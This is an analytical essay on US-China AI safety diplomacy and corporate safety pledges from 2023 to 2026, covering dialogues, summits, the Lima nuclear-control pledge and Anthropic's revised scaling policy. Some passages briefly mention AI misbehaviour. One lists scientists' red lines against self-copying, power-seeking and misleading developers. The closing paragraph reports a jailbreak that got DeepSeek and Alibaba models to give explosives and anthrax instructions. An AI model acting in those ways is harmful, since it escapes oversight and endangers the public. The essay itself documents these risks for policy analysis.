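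The failures support firmer conclusions than the successes do. Biopreparat shows that a legally binding promise may not restrain a state by itself, and the INF dispute shows that even a thoroughly verified one may not last. Showing that an unverified promise worked requires evidence that it changed what a government did, and the best such evidence comes from 1991, when the two sides wanted much the same thing. None of these promises required a state to give up a lead that it thought might be permanent.

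## The first official talks and statements on AI, 2023 to 2024

The first promises the United States and China made about AI required less of them than most of these older promises did. In 2023 and 2024 the two governments held one formal meeting on AI, and their leaders endorsed several principles, none of which required a laboratory or an army to change what it was doing. Experts outside government had started talking earlier and were willing to go further.

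### Talks between experts

Track II talks bring together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials acting in a private capacity. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) cites a count of eight such US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier models.

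The longest-running dialogue, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, deals with AI in national security. Camp and Bachman single out its glossary of AI terms as particularly useful. Translation is an obstacle because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of a model that escapes control, while a Chinese official may hear a proposal about national security.

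Computer scientists began a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in England in October 2023. The participants included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States and Andrew Yao of China. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

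- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval
- take actions to gain undue power
- substantially help people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- persistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

At a third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification.

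These proposals would have constrained developers in both countries, but their signatories could not commit any government. Camp and Bachman also note that most Track II participants come from foreign policy or the military. The scientists' dialogues were unusual in having so many people who understood the technology.

### Bletchley and Woodside

The United States and China first endorsed the same official text on the risks of frontier AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England on November 1, 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to study the risks together and develop policies on them, but each could fit its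 policies to its own "national circumstances", so a government that did almost nothing could still claim to have honoured the declaration.

The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed government-supported testing of new models before and after release. They also planned to share results where they could do so safely. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) came closest of the Bletchley texts to a check on developers. It lists the United States among these countries but not China, and none of the companies was Chinese. It also refers to cooperation between governments "with aligned interests".

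Two weeks later, on November 15, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) records that they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among several areas of cooperation and mentions neither risk nor safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noted at the time that the Chinese version was vaguer.

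According to the Chinese account, Xi also complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". A month earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The two presidents agreed to hold talks on AI but did not publicly agree on their purpose.

### One meeting in Geneva

The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), his delegation included officials from the science and industry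 ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

The two delegations seem to have come with different purposes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts. This slightly overstates the contrast, since China's science ministry and internet regulator also attended. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the foreign ministry's American department took the lead, rather than the agencies that normally negotiate on technical AI questions. Diplomats who manage relations with Washington had good reason to treat chip controls as the main AI issue.

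Each government published its own summary. The American one mentioned concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance and disinformation. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that Beijing objected to "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI. Beijing also wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, which translates the Chinese summary, describes the result as "very limited consensus". Camp and Bachman add that US officials had hoped for an early agreement to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands, but the Geneva talks did not produce one.

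### Why no second round followed

Neither government publicly cancelled the dialogue. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed AI with Xi in Beijing that August, and the Chinese account of his visit mentioned holding a second round at an appropriate time, but none took place under Biden. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, written in May 2026, describes a two-year freeze in which the governments did not formally discuss AI risks.

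US export controls on chips probably did the most damage to the talks. China saw the controls as a direct attack on its AI industry and had little to gain from talks that ignored them. The Biden administration considered them a security measure and would not trade them for concessions. Sullivan told reporters that the United States would restrict advanced chips "so that it is not used against us or our allies", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Each side would have had to abandon a policy it saw as vital to give the other what it most wanted.

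Disputes over Taiwan had already interrupted other talks. Beijing cut off high-level military contacts over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that the two presidents agreed to resume them only at Woodside. In July 2024, two months after Geneva, China suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Those talks were formally separate from the AI dialogue, but they covered nuclear risks, the area in which US officials hoped for a first agreement on AI. The suspension showed how readily Beijing would stop a safety dialogue over an unrelated dispute.

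Sanctions on individuals also hindered talks. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under US sanctions for buying Russian arms, refused to meet his American counterpart in Singapore.

The American election in November 2024 made things worse, because Beijing had little reason to make concessions to officials who might soon be out of office. A few days after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

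### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries cooperated more easily at the UN, where neither had to offer the other anything. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. Camp and Bachman count 123 co-sponsors, including China. In July the assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries use AI. China's ambassador publicly thanked the Americans for their help.

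Each resolution contained a passage that the other country might have found awkward. The American text called on states to stop using AI systems that could not comply with international human rights law. That is the closest thing to a prohibition in any AI text both governments supported in 2023 or 2024. The Chinese text called for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, an obvious reference to American export controls. The United States kept those controls, and China continued to use AI for surveillance.

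Neither government formally breached the resolutions, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding and each state decides for itself whether its systems respect human rights or its trade rules discriminate. Both resolutions also left out military AI.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on November 16, 2024, in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same wording, except with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". USIP calls this the first such statement by China.

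In the Chinese-language report by Xinhua's Han and Yang, the pledge is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance, and its verb means "should maintain". None of these versions mentions AI in the pledge itself, though all of them put the pledge beside other remarks on AI. A short English report, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds "instead of AI" to the pledge.

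The accounts differ more in what surrounds the pledge:

| Subject | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Leaders "affirmed" the need | Leaders "stressed" the need |
| International cooperation and "AI for good for all" | Included | Included |
| Addressing AI risks and improving AI safety | Included | Absent |
| Developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Included | Absent |

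The last omission is odd. Chinese diplomats had themselves called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, as Camp and Bachman note, so the wording can hardly have been the problem. Perhaps Beijing did not want to go on record with even a vague promise to Washington about its conventional forces.

#### Why both could accept it

The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because it had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China probably didn't give up anything either. Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces and has spent years tightening the party's hold on them, so he had little reason to let software decide to use nuclear weapons.

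The pledge also avoided the subjects on which China resists limits. Sullivan distinguished it from arms control, which he told reporters in Lima concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. The pledge covered who makes the final decision, so China did not have to disclose anything about its growing arsenal or slow its growth.

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes "months of reported resistance" from China before the agreement. When a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, he replied only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" and told the press to fill in the gaps. One plausible explanation is that Beijing disliked joining a Western formula but was willing to announce the same idea as an equal, in a meeting between two presidents. It may also have wanted a friendly result to show before Donald Trump took office.

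#### What a breach would look like

The clearest breach would be a system that could order a nuclear launch without a human decision, for example if its sensors indicated that an attack had killed the country's leaders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system close to this, called Perimeter, but by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to give the final order.

Other cases are much less clear. Suppose an AI system warned a president that missiles would land in ten minutes and recommended a counterattack. The president would still decide, but on evidence he had no time to check. The Lima pledge concerns only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, so it does not obviously cover early warning, intelligence analysis or targeting. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications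 unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines. Without them, two officials with the same facts could disagree about whether a country had kept the pledge.

Outsiders usually could not tell whether a general or a computer can order a nuclear launch. A missile silo looks the same in satellite photographs either way, and test flights don't reveal the difference. Neither the United States nor China would let the other inspect its command software, because the inspectors might learn how to disable it. Even if inspectors did read the code, technicians could change it the next day.

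A spy or a defector might reveal an automated launch system, but such evidence is hard to use in public. Basic public information is also scarce. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* notes that a US Defense Intelligence Agency report from the month before the Lima meeting did not mention AI in its pages on Chinese nuclear forces. The agency may know more than it published, but outsiders have no baseline for detecting a change.

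The pledge is not enforceable, because a breach in peacetime would almost certainly go undetected and neither government named a penalty. It may well hold anyway, since leaders ordinarily gain little by giving up their own control. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that either country would hand its weapons to AI.

That could change if a government feared a surprise attack that would kill its leaders before they could respond. Automatic retaliation would then look more attractive. A government that wanted to deter the attack would have a reason to tell its rival about the system, which would expose the breach, but one that only wanted to be sure of striking back could keep it secret. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. That would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide and make them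 more dependent on automated warnings, which the pledge does not clearly cover.

### The military AI summits

In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. The text came out of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The United States launched its own declaration at the first summit and published a revised version in November 2023.

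| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Wrote it | Declined |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

The Hague text mostly invited states to keep talking and to write national policies, so both countries could sign it easily. The American declaration was more specific. Among other things, it called on armed forces to train the people who use AI systems and to be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. Camp and Bachman count 55 countries that endorsed it, and suggest that China may have stayed out to avoid limiting its military options. The declaration's authorship may have mattered as much, because China prefers AI rules to be written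 at the United Nations and this text came from its main rival.

About 60 countries endorsed the nonbinding Seoul blueprint. (AI companies had made safety commitments at a different Seoul summit in May 2024.) In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and this time the United States also declined. The Trump administration was wary of international rules on AI, so American support had depended partly on who was president. Trump and Xi still made their own pledge on human involvement in military AI later that year.

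No REAIM text provided for inspections or penalties, so China's refusals and America's early endorsements do not show whether either country would accept a verified limit.

### What principles without limits can achieve

None of the texts that both governments endorsed in 2023 and 2024 limits computing power, lists forbidden capabilities or requires access for outside testers. The scientists who met in Beijing had proposed specific prohibitions two months before the Geneva talks, but neither government adopted them. The governments accepted only one specific restraint, in Lima, and it covered something neither was known to be planning.

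On December 2, 2024, just over two weeks after the Lima meeting, the Commerce Department restricted exports of the advanced memory used in AI chips and added about 140 companies to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of several minerals used in electronics. In Lima, Xi had told Biden that saying one thing and doing another would damage America's image. But neither step violated anything the two presidents had agreed about AI, because they had agreed on very little.

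Sullivan defended the modesty of the Lima pledge. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", he told reporters. On this view, the early texts matter because they make the next agreement easier to reach. Officials learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, and later negotiators can start from a sentence both leaders have already approved. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with producing the Lima agreement six months later. Sun wants to extend that agreement to Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed procedures for assessing risk. His colleague Xiao Qian recommends narrow projects such as exchanges on testing methods and joint exercises for AI accidents.

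Some of this argument is persuasive. Shared definitions are useful even between governments that distrust each other, because they make it less likely that one will mistake the other's lawful conduct for cheating. Experts can prepare them without waiting for a summit. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says that the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua could explore new issues before the governments had fully formed their positions. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, counts about a dozen informal meetings between Chinese and Western groups since 2023 and wants many more. She thinks trust between the two governments is unrealistic, and that each should try to learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it.

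The claim that the Geneva talks led to the Lima agreement is harder to support. The officials in Geneva announced no progress on nuclear weapons, and American diplomats were already pressing for the pledge before the talks. The pledge could just as easily have come from preparations for the presidents' last meeting. The governments also had little chance to form a habit, since their AI officials met only once, whereas American and Soviet naval officers met every year under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. When asked whether the next administration would carry out the Lima agreement, Sullivan said he had received no assurances of any kind.

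## Company safety promises and the force of reputation, 2023 to 2026

By the time Biden and Xi met in Lima, AI companies in both countries had made promises more specific than anything the two governments had agreed to. They promised to test their models, publish what they found and, in some cases, stop development if a model became too dangerous. These promises carried no penalties of their own, so the companies' record of keeping them gives some idea of what developers will do for the sake of reputation.

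### How reputation could bind

Suppose a company promises to publish safety test results before it releases each new model. Concern for its reputation will hold it to the promise if:

1. the promise is public, and precise enough for outsiders to know what would break it
2. someone outside the company can see a breach
3. an audience that matters to the company, such as customers or investors, hears about the breach and cares
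4. the company expects to lose more from that audience's reaction than it would gain from the breach

If any of these conditions fails, reputation gives the company little reason to keep its word.

A reputation is a prediction about future behaviour, so the damage from a broken promise depends on what people expected beforehand. Customers who already assumed that a company would skip its safety tests learn little when it does. Similarly, the United States and China each already suspect that the other will cheat, so a breach would do little further damage to the trust between them. Both have more to lose with audiences that still expect them to comply.

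### Why states mostly comply

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, lawyers who had held senior posts in the US government, argued that states keep most of their treaty promises without any threat of punishment. Governments rarely sign treaties that don't suit them, and following the rules takes officials less effort than reconsidering them every time. When states fall short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time that change takes. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred reports, questions and technical help to sanctions. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they added that few states can do without good standing in international organisations, so persistent questioning can be effective.

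George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance rates are poor evidence that treaties work, because a government that promises only what it already planned to do will have a perfect record. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. By this standard the Lima pledge on nuclear launches was shallow. Deeper agreements give states more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishments.

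Researchers have tested this point on monetary rules. Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund obligation not to restrict payments for foreign trade were less likely to restrict them than countries that had not. Jana von Stein (2005) answered that governments tended to accept the obligation only when they could already meet it. After correcting for this, she found that the obligation itself had little effect.

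The legal scholar Andrew Guzman gives reputation a larger role. In *How International Law Works* (2008), he distinguishes three ways that breaking a promise can hurt a country. Suppose China promised to report serious AI accidents and then stopped. The United States might stop reporting its own accidents because it no longer received anything in return, which Guzman calls reciprocity. It might retaliate, for example with a tariff, accepting some harm to itself to punish China. China's reputation might also suffer. Other governments, including some that had no part in the original promise, might then demand stricter terms from China in their next agreement or refuse to sign one.

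Guzman expects a broken promise to damage a state's reputation more if the breach is serious, the promise was clear and many states know what happened, and less if the state had a good excuse. He concedes that reputation has the least effect where the stakes are highest, and gives arms control as an example. The 2015 hacking pledge is consistent with this, because the threat of American penalties probably did more than concern for reputation to reduce Chinese intrusions.

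A further objection is that a state has several reputations. Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that governments judge a state separately in trade, security, the environment and other fields, so a breach in one field may do little damage to its reputation in the others. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and has twice withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, yet many governments negotiated trade deals with it in 2025, though they were also facing American tariffs. A country that cheated on an AI agreement might likewise lose credibility on AI but keep it in almost every other field.

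Rachel Brewster (2009) adds that observers may attach a reputation to the leaders in office instead of the state. A president can then break a predecessor's promise and blame the predecessor for making it. If the breach does damage the country's reputation, much of the harm falls on later presidents. This probably weakens American promises more than Chinese ones, since Xi has no term limit. But it also means that Beijing's reputation on AI is largely Xi's own, and his successor could disown it.

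### The American pledges of 2023

Seven American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the first was to "red team" their models, which means having people attack a system to find its flaws. Another was to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without explaining who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

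The July version applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so a company behind the leaders could sign it without taking on any obligations for its next model. The September version closed this gap by covering any new model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored each of the 16 companies on them. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

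The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on the commitment to keep their models' trained parameters secure, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop large models, so the promise made little sense for them. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the commitments than that companies broke them.

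The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Membership may have put pressure on them, but companies that already had large safety teams would also have been the most likely to join the forum and sign early. Downs and his colleagues identified the same problem in treaties. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a promise, each company should report what it has done, partly so that outsiders can see whether the promise changed anything.

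### A promise with a deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made a promise that was much easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out which risks from its models the company considered intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. If it could not, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16, but two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

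AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in the autumn of 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai had still not published a framework in the summer of 2026. It also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full one.

So anyone could see that Z.ai had missed a clear deadline by more than a year. The lapse does not seem to have hurt the company much. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investors may not have known about the promise, or may not have cared. In either case, the pledge met the first two conditions for reputation to work but apparently not the third.

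The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies on their wider record. For its July 2026 index, seven experts reviewed nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3.

| Company | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in Britain) | C |
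| Meta | United States | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- |
| xAI | United States | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F |
| Mistral | France | F |

The grades depend on judgement, since each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. Two indicators also come close to measuring cooperation with the institute itself, because they record whether a company answered its survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. But these two can hardly explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The ranking also does not split by country, as xAI did worse than two of the three Chinese companies.

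### What Chinese developers promised and published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. AI Frontiers describes the text as close to the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association repeated the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign this second version, and outsiders do not know whether it refused.

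China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes one researcher who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and American developers. The paper questions whether the agreement goes that deep, because the Communist Party's political goals shape what the Chinese state means by a safe model. China's technical standard for generative AI services lists 31 safety risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values". A Chinese company could work hard on safety in this sense and still do little about the dangers that worry scientists abroad.

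Two counts indicate how often Chinese developers publish safety results. Concordia AI, the Beijing group behind the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, looked at ten leading developers for its annual report of July 2026. Only five had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the previous year, according to The Korea Times. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine of those models had a result available by launch.

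The two findings are compatible. Concordia placed a developer in the better half if it had published even one result in a year, while SemiAnalysis counted every model, including many from before the companies had promised anything. Neither count measures how much testing the companies did in private. SemiAnalysis also gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so its 3.6 percent cannot be used to compare the countries. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests for a frontier text model that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control together.

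Chinese institutions test these models. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests found high risks in Chinese models but that CAICT published most of the results without naming the models. Customers could learn from these results that some Chinese models are unsafe, but not which ones, so a careless developer loses no more business than a careful one.

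Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law has no general requirement of public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents involving their agents. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later took it down and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state databases.

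A Chinese developer's most powerful audience is its own government. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms and impose conditions before a service reaches the public. A company that disappoints them may lose its market. This gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to obey official rules than reputation alone would. But the rules mostly concern services offered to the public, and the official framework that covers deception and self-improvement by AI models is only guidance.

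### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Its central commitment, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. The 2023 text allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and from October 2024 a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without them. Most people nonetheless understood the pledge to apply regardless of what competitors did.

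On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now includes regular risk reports, some external review of them, and a roadmap of safety goals. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

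Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as more transparent and accountable. Its executives also openly cited competition. One told *Time*, as Semafor reports, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company's reference to "heightened competition" and mentions the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same reasoning leads both players in a prisoner's dilemma to race.

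The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company would not stop the others and might reduce that company's influence over how the industry handles risk. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, its rivals had become stronger and a pause had become more damaging to the company. An unconditional pledge would have restrained the company in exactly that situation.

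Anthropic publicly changed its promise instead of secretly breaking it, and accepted the criticism. A company indifferent to its reputation could have kept the text and ignored it. Outsiders would have found that hard to detect, because Anthropic ran most of the tests and decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold. Concern for its reputation may therefore have made Anthropic honest about its policy without making it keep the restraint it had promised.

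The change also took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, whereas the United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the INF Treaty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. These may be minor, but a government relying on such a document would need to read it every month.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but they still gave it a C+, the same overall grade as in the previous edition and the best of the nine companies. The index compares companies with one another, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. When the leading companies all weaken or drop such pledges, each can keep its place in the ranking, and customers who want a more cautious supplier have no better option.

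Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a slowdown under the right conditions. The institute points out that these conditions include simultaneous, verifiable action by several companies in several countries, among them the United States and China. None of the companies has offered to slow down first. Their willingness to stop has come to depend on an agreement that only the two governments could secure, so it cannot substitute for one.

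### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text. The text describes four "layers of controls and audits" and a plan for regular meetings. The table rates each of these by whether anyone outside the company could see a breach.

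| What the accord describes | What would count as a breach | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models in training and use | Missing controls, or a model that hacks other systems | Usually only after a public incident |
| An internal team to check the controls | No such team, or one without real power | Rarely |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | No auditor, or one that the company can influence | Partly, if the company names it |
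| An independent committee of the board | No committee | Usually, at companies with listed shares |
| Regular meetings on standards | No meetings | The other signatories could |

The 2026 wording is weaker than that of 2023, when the companies wrote that they "commit to" red teaming. It uses the noncommittal "believe" and "should", and Homeland Security News Wire notes that the stronger "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly. But Republic World quotes another sentence near the end, which that commentary doesn't mention: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A critic could fairly hold a company to those words if it never hired an auditor.

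A company that hired a friendly auditor would be harder to accuse. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator and agree with it on what to examine. The four layers have no deadline, and companies have no duty to publish the results. An auditor that found serious problems would report them to a committee of the board, and customers might never hear of them.

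The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it calls for outsiders to assess whether a company's controls work, whereas the earlier text concentrated on flaws in the models. Signatories also acknowledged that Congress might later turn the four layers into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the current terms as an instruction to press ahead, "project optimism" and "police yourselves".

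The accord also leaves unclear who made the promise. Trump signed it and called it "morally binding", but the duties in the text fall on the companies. If Meta failed to appoint an auditor, only Meta would have broken its word. Beijing could complain that Washington had tolerated the failure, but could not claim that the United States had promised to prevent it.

### Who could make a government pay

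A company's reputation matters mainly because its customers can leave, its investors can sell their shares, and its engineers can resign. Nobody can cut ties with a state in the same way, and other governments must keep dealing with the United States and China however little they trust either.

The two kinds of reputation affect each other. Several countries excluded the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks, largely because they feared what Beijing might order it to do. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of the model's public release. That gave customers abroad reason to doubt the reliability of American models, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

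A state can also gain credit from its companies' promises. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported with evident satisfaction that an international scientific report had mentioned the commitments by the 17 Chinese companies. Beijing gained some standing from these promises, and nothing suggests that it lost any when companies failed to keep similar ones.

**Foreign customers** could punish a broken promise most directly, but safety seems to matter less to them than other qualities. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* lists performance and openness near the top of what developers consider when they choose a model. Chinese open-weight models have spread around the world partly for this reason. Anyone who downloads one can keep using it without dealing with the company again, and refusing to download its future free models would be a mild punishment. Customers who pay for access to closed American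 models have more leverage, but they would have to believe that a government had broken its promise and be willing to blame its companies for it.

**Third countries** matter to Beijing, which wants a larger part in writing the rules for AI. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, and offers other countries help in using AI. A proven breach of an AI safety promise could make these countries less willing to accept China's leadership. But many of the governments Beijing is courting want affordable AI more than strict rules, and few could check an accusation against China themselves. Washington has less to lose, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in leading efforts to write international AI rules. If Washington broke a promise, its allies could still refuse to share information or join its export controls, at some risk to their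 own security.

**Domestic publics** have more influence in the United States than in China because American voters can remove a government and private groups can campaign openly. But they can hold a government to its promises only if they know what it promised. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the confidential framework under which his administration reviews frontier models. Because neither officials nor companies would disclose the terms, Americans could not tell whether either was following them. Voters might even approve of a public breach if they thought it kept the country ahead of China.

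Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and there are almost no independent groups that might monitor the leadership's promises. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* finds that independent work on AI safety there has almost no funding, despite the country's 539 billionaires. Part of the reason is a 2016 law that puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party. Nationalist opinion may matter to Beijing, but nationalists are more likely to punish the leadership for a concession to Washington than for a broken promise.

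Scientists are probably the best placed to notice that something is wrong, and both governments place some value on their praise. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* responds to an article in *Nature* that called China the world leader in AI governance and urged other countries to engage with it. The critics tested this claim by using a simple, well-known trick on DeepSeek and Alibaba models, which then gave instructions for making explosives and anthrax.

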